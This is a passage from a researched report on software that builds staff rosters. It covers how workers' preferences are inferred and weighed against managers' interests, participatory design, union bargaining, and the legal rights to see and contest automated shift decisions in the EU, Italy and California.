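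Most of the difference in overtime between men and women came from shifts offered at short notice. Men worked almost twice as many overtime hours as women when supervisors offered the overtime on the same day or the day before, but only 7% more when operators could sign up three months ahead. Unmarried women with dependents worked about 60% fewer short-notice hours than unmarried men with dependents, but only 6% fewer planned hours.

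Software trained on the short-notice offers would learn that these women don't want overtime, and might stop offering it. The planned shifts show that many would take the extra hours if they had time to plan around them. The choice model therefore has to include how much notice workers get, just as it included pay for Carla.

New staff had the least choice. About 95% of the least senior operators had a weekend shift, compared with 28% of the most senior women and 35% of the most senior men. A junior operator's weekend shift shows little about what that person wants, because better shifts had usually gone by the time they picked. To use the picks as data, an analyst would need to know which shifts were still open at each turn, but the MBTA didn't systematically keep detailed records of the picks.

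Operators also used leave and overtime to change when they worked. Until July 2017, they earned one and a half times their wage for any hours beyond eight in a day. An operator could take unpaid family or medical leave to avoid an eight-hour Saturday shift, then work eight hours of overtime on other days and earn 12 hours' pay. At the average wage of $32.68, the operator would earn about $131 more than by working the Saturday shift. Men were more likely than women to make up for leave with overtime. A program that took the records literally would infer that the operator had a family emergency and liked overtime, when the operator may only have wanted Saturday off.

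In March 2016 the MBTA made this leave harder to get. Women's use of it fell from about 35 hours a quarter to 25, but their unexcused absences rose from two hours a quarter to 16 by the third quarter of 2017. Men's unexcused absences rose from two hours to about six. Unexcused absence could lead to suspension or dismissal, so choosing it is stronger evidence of need than making a request that carries no penalty.

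Bolotnyy and Emanuel could not fully determine whether operators' choices reflected their preferences or constraints in their personal lives. An operator who refuses a 5 a.m. shift may dislike early mornings or have nobody to watch her child. Either way, software should avoid giving her that shift now. But if she finds childcare, she may want the early shifts that the software has stopped offering.

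### Asking workers directly

Direct questions can separate reasons that are mixed together in workers' choices. A system could ask Carla whether she would rather work a day shift or a night shift for the same pay, then ask again with $20 or $40 more for the night shift. It could ask an operator about the same overtime shift with one day's notice and with three months' notice. Questions can also cover choices that few rosters would ever offer, such as taking lower pay to avoid an irregular schedule. Bolotnyy and Emanuel cite an experiment by Mas and Pallais (2017) in which women were willing to give up almost 40% of their wages to do so.

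Answering twelve comparison questions at 30 seconds each takes six minutes, or five hours of paid time for a ward of 50 nurses. Repeating them every quarter takes 20 hours a year, which is little compared with the time it takes to make the rosters by hand. But the answers go out of date when somebody has a baby or starts a course, so workers also need a quick way to correct them.

Some workers won't answer surveys, so an objective based on the answers would give them too little influence. Only about a fifth of the hourly workers at the 15 IKEA stores gave usable answers to the survey, and white workers made up 54% of those respondents but 38% of the others. Workers who do reply may exaggerate if they know that their answers decide their shifts. Asking them to divide 100 points among the shifts they want to avoid limits this, because they can't rate every shift as unbearable, but it allows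 them to use the same tactics as in bidding.

Privacy is harder to protect in a roster than in an ordinary survey. An anonymous survey can show that many nurses dislike nights, but software can't use it to keep a particular nurse off nights. For that, her answers must be linked to her name, and the most useful ones may reveal an illness, a religion or a custody arrangement. Inferring her circumstances from other records also intrudes on her privacy. Bolotnyy and Emanuel used tax forms to infer which bus and train operators had dependents, and acknowledged that the forms could miss ageing parents and grandchildren.

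A system can avoid some of this by asking about times instead of reasons. It could let workers mark each period as "can't", "would rather not" or "don't mind", with an optional end date. Ana could mark Saturdays as "can't" until the end of October without telling her employer about her father.

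## Deciding how to weigh managers' and workers' interests

Suppose Ana honestly says a Saturday off is worth $150 to her, and her manager honestly says that granting it is worth $75 to the shop. If cover costs $100, software that uses Ana's figure grants the request, and software that uses the manager's figure refuses it. More data can't settle which figure to use, because each already accurately reflects the view of the person who gave it. Somebody has to decide whose judgement the software's objective should follow.

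### Whose judgement should count

Software that learns from past rosters mostly learns the scheduler's preferences. The best argument for this is that schedulers know things about their staff that nobody has written down. They also keep track of changes in the team. At the University of Yamanashi Hospital, according to Nabeshima and colleagues, a ward has between 15 and 40 nurses, and the number can change while the head nurse is making the roster, as people arrive, retire or transfer. Head nurses are also held responsible for empty shifts, so they have good reason to make sure shifts are covered. But a head nurse can know how a ward runs without knowing how much a lost weekend matters to someone else. Schedulers also have interests of their own, such as a quiet week without complaints, and an objective learned from their rosters will include those too.

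Workers know best how bad a shift is for them. Other people guess badly because workers' tastes differ so much. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being*, asked 25 US shift workers to rank the tasks they did. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. The objection to following only workers' preferences is that rosters also affect other people. If every nurse on a ward has a good reason to be at home on Friday night, a system that optimizes only for their preferences leaves the patients without a nurse.

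The employer pays the wages and is liable if something goes wrong. A shop that spends more on cover than it earns will eventually close, and Ana will lose all her shifts instead of one. But an employer's accounts leave out costs that workers bear. Moneywise's *An NYC mom saw her steady full-time job turn into gig work* describes how LanguageLine, an interpreting company, adopted new scheduling software during a financial crunch. Yves Valerus, an interpreter and single mother of three, would come back from lunch to find her afternoon shift gone. Her income from interpreting fell by 18% in a year. If the system's objective counted only the company's costs, it would treat each cancelled afternoon as a saving.

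The remaining option is for managers and workers to negotiate the objective. People who disagree about what a Saturday is worth can still agree on a number. Ana's manager and the staff might settle on $110 for each refused request, with a limit of two refusals per person a month. Both sides would then know what they had accepted, which they would not if a program inferred the weight from old rosters. But the agreement would also reflect each side's bargaining power, so staff who are short of hours might accept $80. The negotiators can also agree at the expense of people who are absent, such as temporary staff or patients.

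Patients and customers also have a claim, even though they never see the objective. The patient's claim is much stronger, because a patient who rings for help at 3 a.m. can't go to another ward the way a customer who waits too long at the till can go to another shop. A hospital can protect patients by making minimum staffing a hard constraint and having someone with clinical responsibility set the minimum, separately from any bargaining over weekends. Above that minimum, an extra nurse still helps patients, so the objective has to weigh that help against the nurse's evening off.

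### Two rosters and several rules

Even if everybody agreed to follow the workers, the workers would still want different rosters. Combining their preferences takes a rule, and reasonable rules can give different answers. Suppose three workers score how much each of two possible rosters would burden them:

| | First worker | Second worker | Third worker | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
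| Roster X | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Roster Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A rule that minimizes the total burden selects X, despite the heavy burden on one person, because the other two gain more than that person loses. A rule that minimizes the highest individual burden selects Y. This protects whoever is worst off, but sometimes makes the total much higher. For example, the rule would also rank a roster that burdened all three workers 7, for a total of 21, above roster X.

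Both rules rely on scores that the workers report, and those scores can change the result:

| Scores the software uses | Lowest total | Lowest maximum |
|---|---|---|
| As above | X (10 against 12) | Y (8 against 4) |
| Third worker doubles every score | Y (18 against 16) | Y (16 against 8) |
| First worker triples every score | X (12 against 20) | X (8 against 12) |
| Each worker's two scores rescaled to add up to 1 | X (1.07 against 1.93) | X (0.67 against 0.80) |

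(The figure for X comes first in each pair.)

The third worker can reverse the first rule's choice of roster by inflating all their scores by more than 50%. The first worker can reverse the second rule's choice by more than doubling all of theirs. Neither has to lie about which roster they prefer.

Rescaling, in the last line, makes this kind of exaggeration useless, because a worker who doubles both scores gets the same shares as before. But it also removes real differences. If a bad roster hurts the third worker twice as much as the others, perhaps because of an illness, the rescaled scores can't show it. In this example, rescaling even makes the rule meant to protect the worst-off worker choose X.

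Measuring preferences in dollars would put everyone on a common scale, but a worker with little money may name a small sum for a day that matters a lot to them. Counting nights, weekends and refused requests avoids self-reported scores, but it treats two nights as equally bad for everyone who works them.

The comparison also depends on the period over which burdens are added up. Suppose the ward uses roster X every month but gives the heavy burden to a different worker each time. After three months, each worker has a total burden of 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, compared with 12 under roster Y, so rotation leaves everyone better off than equal treatment every month. This works only if the burden comes from the shifts themselves. If the third worker's score is 8 because nobody else can collect her son from school, the ward can't pass that burden to a colleague. The calculation also assumes that everyone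 stays for three months and that one terrible month is no worse than several mildly unpleasant ones.

### Acceptance thresholds

Some researchers have tried to avoid adding up burdens. *A modeling methodology to support nurse rostering practitioners* points out that schedulers may reject the roster with the lowest weighted total because its combination of broken rules is unacceptable. Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds*, replaced weights with a ranked list of targets, each with an acceptance threshold, the worst value that is still acceptable. Most targets have a separate threshold for each nurse.

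The researchers developed 13 targets with practitioners at two Danish hospitals. Limiting the use of float nurses, who come from outside the ward, ranked first. High-priority requests came second and weekend preferences third, while avoiding isolated working days came last. The thresholds have several origins:

- Practitioners' rules of thumb supply a starting value, such as no isolated working days or at most six hours of overtime.
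- The nurses' own requests can loosen it. If a nurse asks for shifts that leave her with an isolated working day, the software raises her threshold for that target.
- For requests, a small optimization model works out how many of a nurse's wishes could fit together if the ward's staffing needs didn't exist. Her threshold is a percentage of that number.
- The number of available staff determines how many float nurses the ward will need.
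- The ward manager sets one threshold directly, the limit on how unevenly spare staff may fall across different days.

Like the Yamanashi system, the software then takes the targets in order of priority, making the excess over each threshold as small as possible before it moves on. If *x*ₙ is the result for nurse *n* and *A*ₙ is her threshold, her excess is

*γ*ₙ = max(0, *x*ₙ − *A*ₙ)

For requests and weekend preferences, the software first minimizes the largest *γ*ₙ on the ward and then the sum of all of them. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues accept that this may increase the total in order to spread it more evenly among nurses. For overtime, the software minimizes only the sum, so one nurse could end up with all the excess. The method therefore uses both rules from the example above, and somebody had to decide which rule applies to each target.

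The thresholds can settle a conflict before either rule applies, in which case whoever sets them has chosen the roster. If all three workers in the example have a threshold of 4, roster Y has no excess and roster X has an excess of 4. If their thresholds are 1, 1 and 8, roster X has no excess and roster Y has a total excess of 6.

The researchers tried the method on 12 four-week rostering problems from the two wards, each with 30 to 47 nurses. When the thresholds were only rules of thumb and the targets for requests and weekend preferences were switched off, every roster missed five to seven targets. With estimated thresholds, none missed more than two. When the request targets were on, the rosters granted 97% of the requests that were possible according to the small models. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the estimated thresholds because they are looser. For example,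 the rule of thumb allowed no isolated working days, while the estimated thresholds allowed 23 to 83 across a ward.

Under the rules of thumb, some nurses got much worse rosters because the software had granted a colleague's requests. Under estimated thresholds, a nurse's request mostly loosens the protections on her own roster. This is a sensible way to discourage exaggeration, since a nurse who asks for more now risks a worse roster herself. It doesn't help a nurse who is afraid to ask, and practitioners still chose the order of the targets. The researchers did not ask the nurses on the two wards to rate the results.

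### Designing the objective with workers

Participatory design means designing a system with the people whose work it will affect. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning jobs and workplaces, according to *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). Trade unions were important partners. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to help its members understand and influence the computer systems that employers were bringing in. A union could use what its members had learned when negotiating with employers, which volunteers recruited by researchers usually can't do.

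WeBuildAI is a method for turning many people's views into one objective. Lee and colleagues tested it over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a US nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops to charities. Its dispatchers matched donations to charities by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places would mean longer drives for the volunteers. Donors, charities, drivers and staff worked through these steps:

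1. The researchers listed the factors people had called important, such as distance, local poverty and the time since a charity's last donation.
2. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated that person's weights from the choices. Participants could also set the weights by hand.
3. Each participant looked at both models and picked the one that represented them better.
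4. For every new donation, all the chosen models ranked the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings into one list for the dispatcher.

The last step used the Borda rule. With *m* options, each voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option they rank *k*th, and the option with the most points wins. In a test on past donations, the resulting system spread food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient.

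Voting would change the choice between the two rosters. Under the Borda rule, X beats Y by two points to one. The third worker can't alter this by doubling any score, because the rule uses only the order of preference. For the same reason, the result would be the same whether X burdened the third worker by 5 or 500. Having more options lets workers exaggerate in a new way. Suppose everyone agrees that another roster, Z, would be the worst. If all three workers rank honestly, X gets 5 points, Y gets 4 and Z gets none. If the third worker falsely ranks X below Z, X drops to 4 points and ties with Y.

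In their 2021 study of shift workers, Lee and colleagues adapted the method to rostering. They first interviewed nine shift workers and two scheduling managers about what mattered in a schedule. The 25 workers mentioned earlier, most of them in fast food and retail, then each used an online tool to build two models, one of the schedules they wanted and one of how a manager should share out shifts fairly. They rated the importance of each factor, chose between pairs of invented schedules or colleagues, and compared their stated weights with those the program had learned.

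The comparisons helped some people discover what they wanted. One woman had said she cared most about her total hours and about working the same number of days each week. Her choices suggested that she cared most about working only on weekdays, and she agreed when she saw this.

The fairness models predicted 84% of a worker's choices, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. A model that weak would represent a worker poorly in any vote, although 15 of the 25 workers preferred it to the weights they had set by hand. The researchers suggest that preferences about schedules depend on combinations of factors, which their model could not express.

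### What workers consider fair

When these workers chose which colleague should get a shift, they mostly considered reliability and performance before need. Making the comparisons led some of them to give need more weight. One said at the end that the hours a person had already received were probably more important than performance. The three managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed preferred to satisfy everyone equally, even if total satisfaction was lower, and to rotate whose wishes came first.

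Health workers in another study had nearly the opposite view of merit. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues, 2020) began with long interviews with three nurses in a retirement home. All three said at first that a fair roster treats everyone the same, but when they discussed actual conflicts, they judged by need. One nurse thought a doctor's appointment should take priority over a visit to the hairdresser.

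The researchers then surveyed 51 health workers, nearly all in Germany and about evenly divided between hospitals and old people's homes. When asked what fairness in scheduling meant, 25 mentioned only equality, 11 only need, and another 11 both. Nobody mentioned rewarding people for past effort.

Each participant next read 18 short descriptions of a conflict in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. The two gave reasons based on need (a friend's wedding), equality (hardly any wishes granted recently) or past effort (often standing in for sick colleagues). For half of the participants, the software always decided who won. For the rest, the software asked the two colleagues to find a solution together. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings:

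| Reason | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past effort | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Ratings did not depend significantly on whether the participant or the colleague got the day off. That is encouraging, but the wedding was hypothetical, and it is easier to be generous when no real day off is at stake.

Joint decisions scored 4.84 and the software's decisions 4.33. Uhde and colleagues report this difference as significant, but by the usual two-sided test, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if people had no real preference. *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, an online experiment with 94 people, also supports joint decisions, finding that involving workers in resolving conflicts had better effects on well-being,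 fairness and team spirit than full automation. Neither experiment can show how colleagues would feel after negotiating repeatedly over a year. The 2020 study also left out the human scheduler, who makes these decisions on most wards.

Deciding by need seriously disadvantages people whose needs are less visible. The youngest nurse in the interviews had heard that she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations. She said this made her feel like a robot. Deciding by need also requires people to give reasons, and two of the three nurses objected to explaining their private lives to colleagues.

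Uhde and colleagues propose that software share out free weekends and granted wishes equally, then find the remaining conflicts and suggest when the two people involved could next meet to talk. If they can't agree, the ward could toss a coin or favour whoever has lost more often. To do the latter, it would have to decide whether a loss from five years ago counts as much as one from three months ago, and how to compare part-time and full-time workers.

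Staff may also avoid conflicts before any software detects them. In *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) observed several ways colleagues do this, and recommend that software support these practices instead of treating shifts as something to compete for. A system that learned only from recorded requests would miss a request that a nurse dropped for a colleague's sake.

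There is less evidence from rosters that people actually worked. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that made complete shift plans for 156 nurses and explained its workload forecasts to them. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors, and the nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But understanding a forecast doesn't give nurses a say in the system's objective, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read explanations. Renggli, Sariyar and colleagues, who ran the Swiss focus groups mentioned earlier, cite research by Shiri and colleagues in which digital software for participatory scheduling improved employees' sleep, their control over their hours and how able they felt to work. It had no effect on psychological distress or on conflicts between work and private life.

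### Consultation, volunteers and majorities

Critics say that participatory projects often collect people's views but leave the important decisions to others. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects asked people about particular settings without giving them power over key design decisions. In a rostering project, nurses might choose the penalty for a split weekend but have no say in how many nurses the hospital employs.

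A small change to a model's settings can matter a good deal to workers, and researchers may make it without asking them. After the Swiss focus groups, Renggli and colleagues modelled one week in a hospital training unit. The model required each of the 33 nurses to work at least four days, which put as many as 20 people on some shifts. Lowering the minimum to two days made the roster more efficient. In a workplace that pays by the hour, the same change could halve somebody's wages.

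*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes a related objection, using the example of software that assigns students to schools. It argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation. For example, three workers choosing between rosters X and Y can't vote to hire a fourth. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* (2024) describes an Australian project that involved staff earlier in the process, with nurses and midwives working out principles for rosters through a survey, discussion groups and workshops. This approach lets staff raise problems that a list of options leaves out, but the principles only have an effect if a hospital agrees to follow them.

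Relying on volunteers is another weakness. In the food-donation study, Lee and colleagues recruited by email and accepted people roughly in the order they replied. All but one of the 23 participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey question about education had at least a bachelor's degree. Eight dropped out after the first sessions. The people who ate the food took no part, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so charity staff spoke on their behalf. Similarly, a 2 p.m. workshop on a ward would leave out the night staff. A hospital could choose participants at random from each shift and contract type, and pay them for their time.

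A perfectly representative group can still treat a few people badly. Suppose ten nurses vote on whether to share the night shifts or give them all to the newest nurse. Nine gain from the second option, so it wins nine to one, and it would also win under a Borda count. Better models of each nurse's preferences would only make that outcome more certain. The ward needs a limit that no vote can override, such as a maximum number of nights per person, or a rule that puts reducing the largest individual burden ahead of reducing the total.

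### Works councils and unions

Workers have more influence when an employer needs their agreement. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to set daily start and end times, spread hours over the week, or introduce technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A council can therefore ask to see a rostering system's weights before agreeing to it, and since 2021 the law has made it easier for councils to bring in an outside expert on AI. (Public and church-run hospitals come under separate rules.) These collective powers work differently from an individual employee's right to contest a roster.

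In the US, workers usually have to form a union before they can negotiate working conditions. At LanguageLine, Valerus and other interpreters are trying to join the Communications Workers of America. According to Moneywise, the gap between calls had shrunk from two minutes to 15 seconds, and the interpreters hope to negotiate over breaks and back-to-back calls. A former interpreter said the pace had caused mistakes. The company replied that it "categorically" does not want this and that a health and safety committee reviews complaints.

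Hotel workers at Marriott have already won a contract that requires management to give 165 days' warning before introducing a new technology. Their union negotiated it after complaining about an app that sent cleaners up and down between floors in an order that seemed random, which tired them and wasted time. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a local branch of the hotel workers' union, told the US Senate that harsh working conditions are "management decisions" rather than an automatic result of software.

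A union can also favor the majority of its members over the rest. At Boston's unionized transport authority, drivers picked shifts by seniority, which left nearly all the newest ones working weekends. A contract that wrote seniority into a rostering system would ensure that new staff kept getting those shifts. Members who bargain over the system's objective therefore need to see how it affects the newest person on the roster as well as the average one.

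A notice period like Marriott's leaves time to check this. In 165 days, a ward could use real requests to make five four-week trial rosters under different rules, while people kept working the old rosters. One fast-food manager interviewed for Lee and colleagues' 2021 study thought the fairest method would be to test several schedules and ask employees what they thought of them.

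## Legal rights to see and contest an automated roster

A worker with no union or works council has to rely on the rights the law gives individuals, and few of these laws mention rosters. How much such a law helps someone like Ana depends on whether it covers shift assignment, what her employer must tell her, including whether she can see the system's objective or only the resulting roster, and who can challenge that roster.

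### The Bologna ruling

In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on software that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to decide which riders got first choice of shifts. Deliveroo estimated how many riders it would need each week and offered a matching number of slots. According to Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, the riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m. on Sunday. Others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what was left.

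The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a slot, didn't cancel at least 24 hours ahead, and didn't log in within 15 minutes of the start. Participation depended on how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, and Sundays, when most people order food.

Suppose two riders drop out of a Friday slot three hours before it starts, one to go to a party and the other to join a strike. Their scores fall by the same amount, and both may have to book later the following week. Three local unions sued over this kind of scoring, and also raised the cases of riders who were ill or had to look after a child.

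The court found indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects "belief", which the judge read to include union membership and activity. Deliveroo argued that a striking rider could log in and make no deliveries. The judge answered that the rider would have to travel to the work zone to log in, which is incompatible with a strike. A witness said that Deliveroo could prevent a score from falling after some accidents or a technical fault, so the system allowed exceptions.

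The ruling doesn't forbid employers from ranking workers or penalizing missed shifts, and the rider who went to the party would have no claim under it. But a program that learned from attendance records who "reliably" works on Fridays could disadvantage strikers in the same way, even if nobody programmed a penalty for cancelling.

Two features of discrimination law made the case possible. The unions could sue without naming a rider who had lost work. They also only had to present facts that suggested discrimination, after which Deliveroo had to prove there was none. Deliveroo gave the court no evidence of how the system actually worked, which counted against it. The judge ordered the company to publish the decision and pay €50,000 to the unions, not the riders. Deliveroo had stopped using the system that November. In a statement quoted by Lomas in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory'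 rider-ranking algorithm*, it described the booking model as "historic" and optional.

### New rights in Italy and for platform workers

Italy's Legislative Decree 104/2022 has since expanded the written information that all workers must receive, according to Eurofound's *Italy* (2022). It also requires employers to disclose the main parameters used to program or train automated systems that assign tasks, which comes close to a right to see a learned objective. But a 2023 amendment exempted systems protected by industrial or commercial secrecy and limited the duty to fully automated systems, so a shop whose manager approves each roster can argue that the duty does not apply to it.

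Legislative Decree 208/2026, which implements the EU's Platform Work Directive, took effect on December 2, 2026, and gives platform workers, such as delivery riders, stronger rights. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that platforms must explain how their algorithms work, what they are for and which criteria they use. Riders will be able to learn, for example, how much customer reviews affect their work. Trained staff must have the authority to change or cancel the system's decisions. Fines run from €3,000 to €10,000, and up to €60,000 for serious violations that affect at least 50 workers.

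The decree also prohibits software alone from deactivating a rider's account, except for up to 72 hours on security grounds. That rule wouldn't help a rider who keeps the account but loses desirable Friday slots. The directive's other provisions would help, because they cover access to work and working time. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each. In 2020 such a rule would have obliged Deliveroo to tell riders how much weight a missed slot carried compared with a weekend evening.

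Riders can also ask the platform to explain and review a decision that software made or supported. The platform has up to two weeks to answer a request for review. If it publishes a roster 14 days ahead and a rider objects the same day, the answer may arrive on the day of the disputed shift.

The directive applies only to platform work, as Mondaq notes. It may cover a nurse who finds shifts through a staffing app, but it does not cover Ana or a nurse on a hospital's own staff.

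### Personal data and automated decisions

Employees elsewhere in the EU can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It would entitle Ana to a copy of the data her employer holds about her, including any requests it recorded. It also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Employers may still make such decisions in some cases, for instance when a contract makes them necessary. Ana could then normally give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. She would also be entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

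Whether a roster has a significant enough effect depends on the case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's automatic allocation of rides had such an effect. Losing eight hours' pay every week probably would too, but one refused Saturday might not.

The rule's limit to "solely" automated decisions is a bigger obstacle. The rule doesn't apply if a manager really reviews the roster, though it probably still does if the manager approves a hundred assignments unread. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a proposed roster.

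In a 2025 case, also about credit, the court held that people must receive an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the company might show how different personal data would have changed the result. Ana could learn, for example, that she would have had her Saturday off if she had asked a week earlier. She still wouldn't learn why the shop puts so little weight on late requests, or have any say in changing that. Access to her own data also wouldn't let her check whether Ben's late requests were treated better.

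### When the AI Act treats a roster as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their purpose. In employment, these include systems used to make decisions that affect the terms of a job, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor or evaluate workers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a retail scheduler as an example of a high-risk system. It ranks workers for each slot by their punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and willingness to accept offers, and those ranked lower may get fewer shifts. By contrast, allocating work by the availability that workers have entered themselves doesn't count as using personal traits. The guidelines don't discuss learned rosters specifically, but their reasoning suggests these answers:

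| What the software uses | Does it allocate tasks by behaviour or traits? |
|---|---|
| Availability that Ana entered, or a required licence | No |
| How often Ana misses or declines shifts | Yes |
| A pattern learned from the shifts Ana has worked | Probably |
| One weight on refused requests for all staff, learned from the manager's decisions | Probably not |

ORTEC's prototype, which scored how likely each nurse was to work each duty, belongs in the third row. The guidelines treat unavailability as neutral because it prevents somebody from doing the work. Ana's habit of working on Tuesdays doesn't prevent her from working on Wednesdays, and the software learned it from her behaviour, so an employer's argument that the score merely estimates availability would be hard to defend. If the system profiles workers in this way, its supplier also can't use the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory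 tasks.

In the last row, the weight reflects the manager's behaviour, not Ana's, but the system could still be high-risk because of what it decides. Under the guidelines, working time and rest are among the terms of a job, and decisions that affect them include refusing leave and significantly changing regular hours. Moving a lunch break within a shift is too minor to count. A manager's final approval doesn't change this classification if the manager relies significantly on the software's proposal.

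If the system is high-risk, the employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using it. A worker significantly affected by a decision can also ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act doesn't entitle the worker to the system's weights or to a different roster.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, which for private employers generally lasts until the system's design changes significantly. The draft guidelines could also change. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected a final version by the end of 2026, but it won't bind the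 courts.

### California and New York City

Three US laws that might seem to help workers like Ana differ in how far they reach:

| | California's privacy rules | California's SB 947 | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are shifts covered? | Yes, as "assignment of work", if software replaces human judgement | Not by name; the main duties concern discipline and dismissal | No, only hiring and promotion |
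| What can the worker learn? | How the system works and how the employer used it | Which of their own data the system used | That the employer uses a tool, and a summary of its bias audit |
| What can the worker contest? | Use of the system, with an exception for assigning work | A breach of the law, by complaint to the Labor Commissioner | No right to appeal a decision |
| When does it apply? | From January 1, 2027, for systems already in use | From July 1, 2027 | Enforced since July 2023 |

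The privacy rules come closest to covering a roster. According to the law firm Littler, they apply to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data. Non-profits don't have to comply, so many US hospitals are exempt. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists what the notice must contain, including the system's intended outputs and people's role in the decision.

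Employers can avoid these California duties by having a person review the software's output, since the rules apply only to output used without human involvement, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The reviewer must understand the output, consider it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If a store manager meets these conditions for every roster, the California rules don't apply to the shop, although the same software could still be high-risk in the EU.

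California's SB 947, a law signed on September 30, 2026, requires a human check when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the signed text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page. The employee must receive a notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The text doesn't mention scheduling or define discipline. If software cut Ana's hours because she had missed shifts, she could argue that the cut was disciplinary, but a court might see it as ordinary rostering.

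The law's broader prohibitions could apply to a roster. Employers may not use software to break labour laws, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalize them for it. Los Angeles shop workers may refuse shifts added after the schedule is published, so giving Ana fewer hours because the software predicts she is likely to refuse could break the last of these rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

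The bill originally banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. That might have ruled out software that predicts who will work each shift, but the signed law contains no such general ban.

In California, too, discrimination law applies to rosters. State rules in effect since October 2025 impose anti-discrimination duties on employers that use automated systems, and CDF Labor Law (2026) advises employers to list every tool that schedules workers. A claim like the one in Bologna might therefore succeed there if it concerned a characteristic that state law protects. But a worker would first need some evidence of unequal treatment, which is hard to get without seeing colleagues' rosters.

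No federal law gives US shop workers a general right to know how their shifts are assigned. Unless a state or local law or a union contract requires it, an employer does not have to explain what the roster is designed to achieve or even say that software made it. New York City requires shops to give workers notice of their schedules, but neither that rule nor Local Law 144 entitles a cashier to know why somebody else got the better shifts.

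### Trade secrets and compliance costs

Employers and suppliers object that explaining a system would give away trade secrets. A supplier's method of searching through millions of possible rosters may well be a trade secret. The case for keeping the weights secret is weaker, because they describe what the employer wants rather than how the software finds it. The organisers of the nurse rostering competition published every penalty in the objective, and the teams still had plenty to compete over. A supplier that learned its weights from many customers' rosters has a stronger claim to secrecy, but those weights also subject workers to the priorities of managers at other organisations.

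Lawmakers and courts differ on whether an employer can withhold information as a trade secret. Italy's 2023 amendment exempts secret systems entirely, and California's privacy rules let businesses leave trade secrets out of their notices and replies. In a 2025 ruling, the EU Court of Justice required companies to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This protects real trade secrets but prevents an employer from withholding information merely by claiming that it is secret.

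Workers who know the rules may also game them. If Ana learns that the software favours people with several recent refusals, she may ask for Saturdays she doesn't need. But people on good terms with the manager often know the unwritten rules already, so publishing the rules would mostly help everyone else.

Compliance also costs money. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) complained that the draft privacy rules conflicted with existing legal rights and exemptions. Littler argued that making an exception for every worker who opts out could cancel the benefits of automation. In rostering, for example, if Ana opts out, somebody has to fit her in by hand around the shifts that software has given everyone else. The final rules largely resolve this objection by allowing an exception for assigning work if the system meets certain conditions.

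Explaining a decision usually takes less work than making an exception. Suppose a chain has 2,000 workers, one in 50 asks for an explanation each year, and each answer takes an hour. That comes to 40 hours a year, plus the time needed to set up the process. Finding the reason within an hour is realistic if the software uses a short list of weights, but much less so if it predicts assignments from thousands of past shifts, as ORTEC's prototype did. An employer that expects such questions should check how easily staff can find the reason for an assignment before buying the software.

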